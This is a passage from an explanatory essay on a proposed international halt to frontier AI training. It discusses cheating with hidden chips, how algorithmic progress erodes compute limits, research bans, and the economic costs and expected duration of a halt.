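Cheating by members is a harder problem. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach the treaty's training limit. A hidden data centre with 10,000, near the smallest size that satellites reliably find, would take

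2 years × 16 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 1.2 days

and could repeat a run the size of Grok 4's in about 1.6 years. Ending production wouldn't prevent this, but it would stop the cheater from adding chips. On the earlier estimate that 22 to 64 percent of chips would still work after five years, a hidden million would shrink to between 220,000 and 640,000. Koopmanschap and Barten do not work out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what would happen after they caught a violation. One idea, described in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), is for members to hold digital keys to one another's AI hardware, so that any of them could stop it by withholding a key.

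Algorithmic progress would weaken a halt even if nobody cheated. Scher and colleagues assume the lowest of the rates mentioned earlier, a threefold fall in training compute each year. Suppose that a dangerous model would take 10²⁶ operations today, a hundred times the treaty's limit. After five years it would take

10²⁶ ÷ 3⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²³

which is below the limit. Progress could also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut training needs by a factor of about seven on its own.

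In July 2025 Barnett and colleagues suggested that a production moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades even without limits on research. This seems much too hopeful if research brings a threefold improvement each year. The draft treaty they helped write later that year would ban research on more powerful general-purpose AI, better AI chips and ways to make them. They think inspectors could check compliance because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But Barnett warns that rules aimed at human researchers will achieve less as AI systems take over more of the research.

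The last objection is that a halt would also delay medical discoveries, cheaper services and economic growth. Gwern wrote in the early essay that slower growth kills people too. Because of these losses, most proposals plan for the restrictions to end, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. MIRI's conditions for lifting them include a years-long record of solving problems in keeping AI under control, which could take decades to build.

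The expected length of a halt would affect how well it worked. If chipmakers expected it to end within a few years, they would keep their engineers and machines ready, and a government that broke the agreement could restart production quickly. If they expected it to last for decades, engineers would leave and suppliers would close. Breaking the agreement would then take much longer, but so would restarting production once people decided it was safe.
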